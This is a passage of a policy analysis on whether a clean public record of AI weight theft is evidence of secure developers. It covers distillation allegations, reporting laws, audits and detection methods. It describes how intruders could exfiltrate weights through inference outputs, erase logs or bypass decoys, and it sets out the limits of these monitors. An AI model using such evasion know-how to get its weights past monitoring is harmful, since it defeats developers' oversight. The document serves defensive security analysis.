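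K3's performance also fits the ordinary explanation. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks but trailed the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider. A company that wanted to sell a stolen copy of Fable 5 could have offered a model that performed closer to it.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so Anthropic could compare them with its own. Anthropic said distillation by Chinese companies was real, but it did not tie its findings to K3. In September, it presented evidence that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude. The evidence covered nearly 300,000 requests in one case and 5,380 fake accounts, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. It concerns access to Claude and does not suggest that Moonshot had any of Anthropic's weights.

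### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November 2026. It finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The foreword describes distillation by developers who use fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to harvest the models' outputs, and it calls the result "stolen intelligence".

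Neither Bot Mutiny's account nor Smalley's (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions any allegation that China stole a frontier model's weights. This is only modest evidence that the government knows of no theft, because the committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models rather than break-ins at American laboratories, and their report has a classified annex.

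The report also cites an estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If the estimate is right, Chinese developers can make progress by legally buying some of the human expertise that goes into American models instead of stealing it.

Another gain might look more suspicious. In September 2026, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier, so Zhipu could not simply have bought access to it.

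But five months is close to the usual lag. Zhipu could have developed the ability itself or distilled it from other American models. A match in one field also does not mean the two models are alike overall. The weights of Zhipu's model are public, so Anthropic could compare them with Mythos Preview's.

### Which uses a rival's products would reveal

The estimates below are for thefts by a state within the past four years. They cover only what the public could learn from a rival's products, and exclude cases where the state exposes its own theft by openly publishing the weights.

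| Use | Chance that the thief does this | Chance that it publicly reveals the theft | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases or sells a disguised copy | 2–10% | 50–80% | 1–8% |
| Releases or sells a new model trained on the stolen one | 20–50% | 1–5% | 0.2–2.5% |
| Keeps every use secret | The remainder | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| **Any use** | | | **About 1–10%** |

All the inputs are judgements. The first chance is low because a thief has little reason to sell a copy that the developer could recognise. The second row allows for states that share the weights with their own companies, but a model trained on stolen weights would be hard to tell apart from one trained on answers obtained through fake accounts.

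The public would therefore probably hear about a company that sold a barely altered copy of Claude. A rival's products would probably not reveal that an intelligence service had used the same weights to find software flaws, or that a laboratory had used them to train its next model.

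## What would make a clean record more informative?

The absence of a publicly known theft would be better evidence of security if developers noticed more thefts and more of those thefts became public. Both changes would raise *d*, the chance that a successful theft is public by now. Raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the cap on the likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − *d*), from 1.25 to 5. Someone who starts out 20% confident that developers can resist states could then become up to 56% confident, rather than up to 24%.

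Improving either detection or reporting alone would achieve much less than improving both. The first two rows below use the low and high estimates for a private developer, and the others show the effect of improvements. All the rows leave out the possibility that someone on the thief's side exposes the theft.

| Developer knows of the theft | Public hears, if the developer knows | *d* | Cap on the ratio | Highest belief, starting from 20% |
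|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 21% |
| 56% | 67% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 56% | 100% | 0.56 | 2.3 | 36% |
| 90% | 67% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 5.3 | 57% |

The record reaches these limits only if it is certain that a state tried and that weak defences failed. In the first worked case, where the chance of an attempt is 50%, increasing *d* to 0.8 raises the probability of resistance only from 21% to 26%. Measures that also reveal failed attempts are therefore especially useful.

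### Noticing more thefts

#### Long-kept access logs

A log of every read of the weights is more useful if the developer keeps it for years. Suppose intruders stay hidden for 393 days on average, as in the BRICKSTORM campaign, with the same risk of discovery each day. When the developer finds one, a 90-day log still covers the day of entry in only 20% of cases, a one-year log in 60%, and a three-year log in 94%.

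Even a long log can miss a theft by an employee whose job includes reading the weights, or a theft from a partner that keeps no log. An intruder with administrator rights might also delete the evidence, unless the log is on a separate system that only accepts new entries. The EU code's five-year record-keeping rule doesn't help here, because it applies only once the company knows about an incident.

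#### Searches by outsiders

A developer could hire independent investigators to look for past intruders without waiting for a security alert. Anthropic's search of its transcripts was internal and looked for misbehaviour by its own models, not for spies.

Suppose that, in the first worked case, investigators would find 70% of the thefts that are still secret. If they searched and publicly reported finding nothing, the probability of a secret theft would fall from 28% to 10%, and the probability that developers can resist states would rise from 21% to 26%. The second change is smaller because the search can't rule out that no state tried.

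Investigators searching for intruders would miss a thief who had erased the traces or used equipment that keeps no records. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a broader check through protocols for auditing AI companies' security. The industry and government leaders it consulted ranked these protocols seventh among the most important priorities.

#### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to read it is suspicious. A developer could store nine decoys beside the real weights, with similar names and sizes, and attach an alarm to each. An intruder who couldn't tell the ten files apart and opened one at random would have a 90% chance of setting off an alarm. The alarm might alert the developer before the intruder reached the real weights.

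Decoys don't work against a thief who knows which file is real, as an employee who works on the model probably would. If half of all thieves know this, the nine decoys catch only 45% of all thieves. Symantec's imitation AI service shows that decoys attract hackers on the open internet, but a state's hackers inside a developer's network would probably be more careful. Developers also have reason to keep their decoys secret, so the public would need an auditor to confirm that the decoys exist and work.

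#### Checking the model's outputs

Limiting outgoing data isn't practical for a popular service, so the developer also needs to check whether the text it sends out is what the model should have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies how to do this when an intruder controls a server running the model and tries to smuggle the weights out in its answers.

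In this scheme, the developer records each request and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of requests. The same model with the same seed should produce almost the same answer, so a large difference is suspicious. Rerunning a request takes less computing time than answering it the first time, because the server can check all the words of an existing answer at once.

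Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of the model's answers, which would make the theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

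The delay gives the developer's other defences time to work. If the developer finds half of all intruders within 122 days, the delay raises its chance of finding one before the copy is complete from 0.6% to 68%.

The number of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. If the rate applies to each token, checking a million tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The frontier models of 2026 are also far larger than those in the experiments.

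The scheme assumes that the intruder can't alter the records, get into the checking server or predict which answers it will sample. It also assumes the weights have no other way out, so it would miss an employee who carried them away on a drive. One of the paper's five authors worked at Anthropic, which suggests at least one developer is interested in the method but doesn't show that the company uses it.

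### Telling the public more

#### A duty to report every theft

A law could require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such a law would cover espionage, which California's and New York's laws mostly leave out. It could not reveal thefts developers had missed, and a developer that feared having to report a theft might search less carefully. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also requiring regular searches.

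The EU code comes closest to such a duty, though the reports go to officials. Illinois's new law, SB 315, keeps the narrower approach. The bill's text before signature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report such an incident within 72 hours of when they have good reason to believe it happened.

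Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026, according to Alper's French-language Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He requested data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and on their defences against such theft.

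The request covers failed attempts, which are better evidence of resistance than the absence of known thefts. But the companies can decline to answer, and they can report only the attempts they noticed.

#### Confidential reports with published totals

Developers might report thefts more readily if officials published only the total number. The public would learn that a theft had happened without learning which company was the victim or how anyone had found out.

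By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, Illinois's emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. It must leave out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's cybersecurity. If a report listed no thefts, there might have been none, or there might have been some that hurt nobody or that the agency had to leave out.

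A total of zero would be much better evidence if every frontier developer reported every theft it detected, and the agency said whether it had withheld any cases. The total would still leave out thefts that developers had missed. Because there are few frontier developers, a total of one would lead people to guess which company was the victim.

Companies could also share information without publishing it. *AI Security Priorities* ranks information and incident sharing second among its priorities and proposes trusted channels between AI companies, the wider industry and government. Warnings shared this way would improve detection even if the public did not hear about them at the time.

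#### Signed statements

A developer could publish a signed statement of what it searched and over what period. For example, it could say that it reviewed every read of a named model's weights from January to December, at its own sites and its partners', and found no unauthorised copy. If true, the statement would rule out that the developer noticed a theft in those records and kept quiet.

Lying in such a statement could be illegal, because Illinois, like California, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

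The value of an honest statement still depends on how well the developer looked for theft. If the developer would have known about 56% of thefts, the statement raises the cap on the likelihood ratio to 2.3, but at 15% the cap is only 1.2. A vague statement that the company "has no evidence of theft" could mean that it had not looked.

If a company published a statement every year and then stopped, people would suspect a theft. But it might have stopped for another reason, such as a change of lawyers or a government request for secrecy.

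### What the new audits would cover

Auditors could check whether a developer does what it claims without publishing details that would help a thief. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year.

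The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the plan must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. This wording can reasonably be read to include the weights of a closed model already on sale, because the company has released access to the model but not its weights.

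However, the law lets the company decide how strong those defences should be. A developer whose plan covered only criminals and insiders could follow it, pass the audit and still be vulnerable to states. The law also does not explicitly require auditors to search for past thefts, although they might come across one while reviewing the company's controls.

The lead auditor must sign the report. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security, so officials and the public might not see the parts that matter most for judging whether it can resist states.

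In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that the six companies signed voluntarily.

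| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Does it name the security of weights? | Yes | No |
| Does it set a level of security against states? | No | No |
| Does it require a search for past thefts? | No | No |
| Who receives the auditor's findings? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

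The controls named in the accord concern how the models behave, including whether they hack other systems, so an auditor could do everything the accord asks without examining whether a spy could copy the weights. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method, but the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. They could use those meetings to add weight security to the standards.

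Other governments may require audits too. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that was later dropped in negotiations over the RAISE Act.

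### Why forecasts share the blind spot

Forecasting sites can combine many people's judgements, but someone still has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* covers whether a frontier laboratory's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030. Only six people had forecast by December 2024, too few to rely heavily on the result.

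A secret theft could not settle this forecasting question, so a sensible forecaster would estimate the chance that a theft both happens and becomes public. If a theft has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of becoming known in time, the theft part of the forecast should be 12%. Reading 12% as the chance of a theft would understate the risk by a factor of five. The question also counts leaks, which are more likely to become public.

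Questions on Manifold, a prediction market, would have the same limitation if their answers depended on public reports. Forecasters might know more than the average reader about attempted thefts or defences, but a clean record can't show whether their estimates of secret thefts were right.

### Testing the defences directly

In an attack exercise, a developer hires a team to try to steal its weights. Unlike with a clean record, people then know that a serious attempt took place, how capable the attackers were and whether they succeeded.

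The table uses the inputs from the first worked case, in which a state has an 80% chance of beating weak defences and a 5% chance of beating resistant ones. The weaker team's chances are 30% and 1%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief in resistance, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, with *d* at 0.2 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Clean record, with *d* at 0.8 | 1.44 | 26% |
| A team with a state's skills fails | 4.75 | 54% |
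| A weaker team fails | 1.41 | 26% |

So the team's skill matters a great deal. On RAND's scale, a realistic test of SL4 would involve about 100 people for a year and cost up to $10 million, which a frontier developer could afford. A full test of SL5 could involve 1,000 people and cost up to $1 billion. It would probably need an intelligence agency, which might not want to risk exposing its secret methods in an exercise.

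Developers can recruit some of the necessary experience. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Such recruits could help plan realistic attacks, but a few of them would not give a company the tools or infrastructure of a state.

An exercise is also easier to withstand than a real attack because the team can't legally blackmail an employee or break into a supplier without permission. The team should try to steal a harmless file the same size as the weights, so that the test doesn't create another copy of them for someone to steal. The developer and the team could agree in advance to announce the outcome, so that the developer can't publish only flattering results.

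*AI Security Priorities* ranks standards for top-tier attack exercises second among the most cost-effective priorities. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such exercises to AI developers and helped design the study. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this had biased the recommendations.

Even a perfect exercise tests only the defences in place at the time. If a developer withstood one in 2027, it would still not know whether a state had copied its weights in 2024. To find that out, it would have to search whatever records it had kept.
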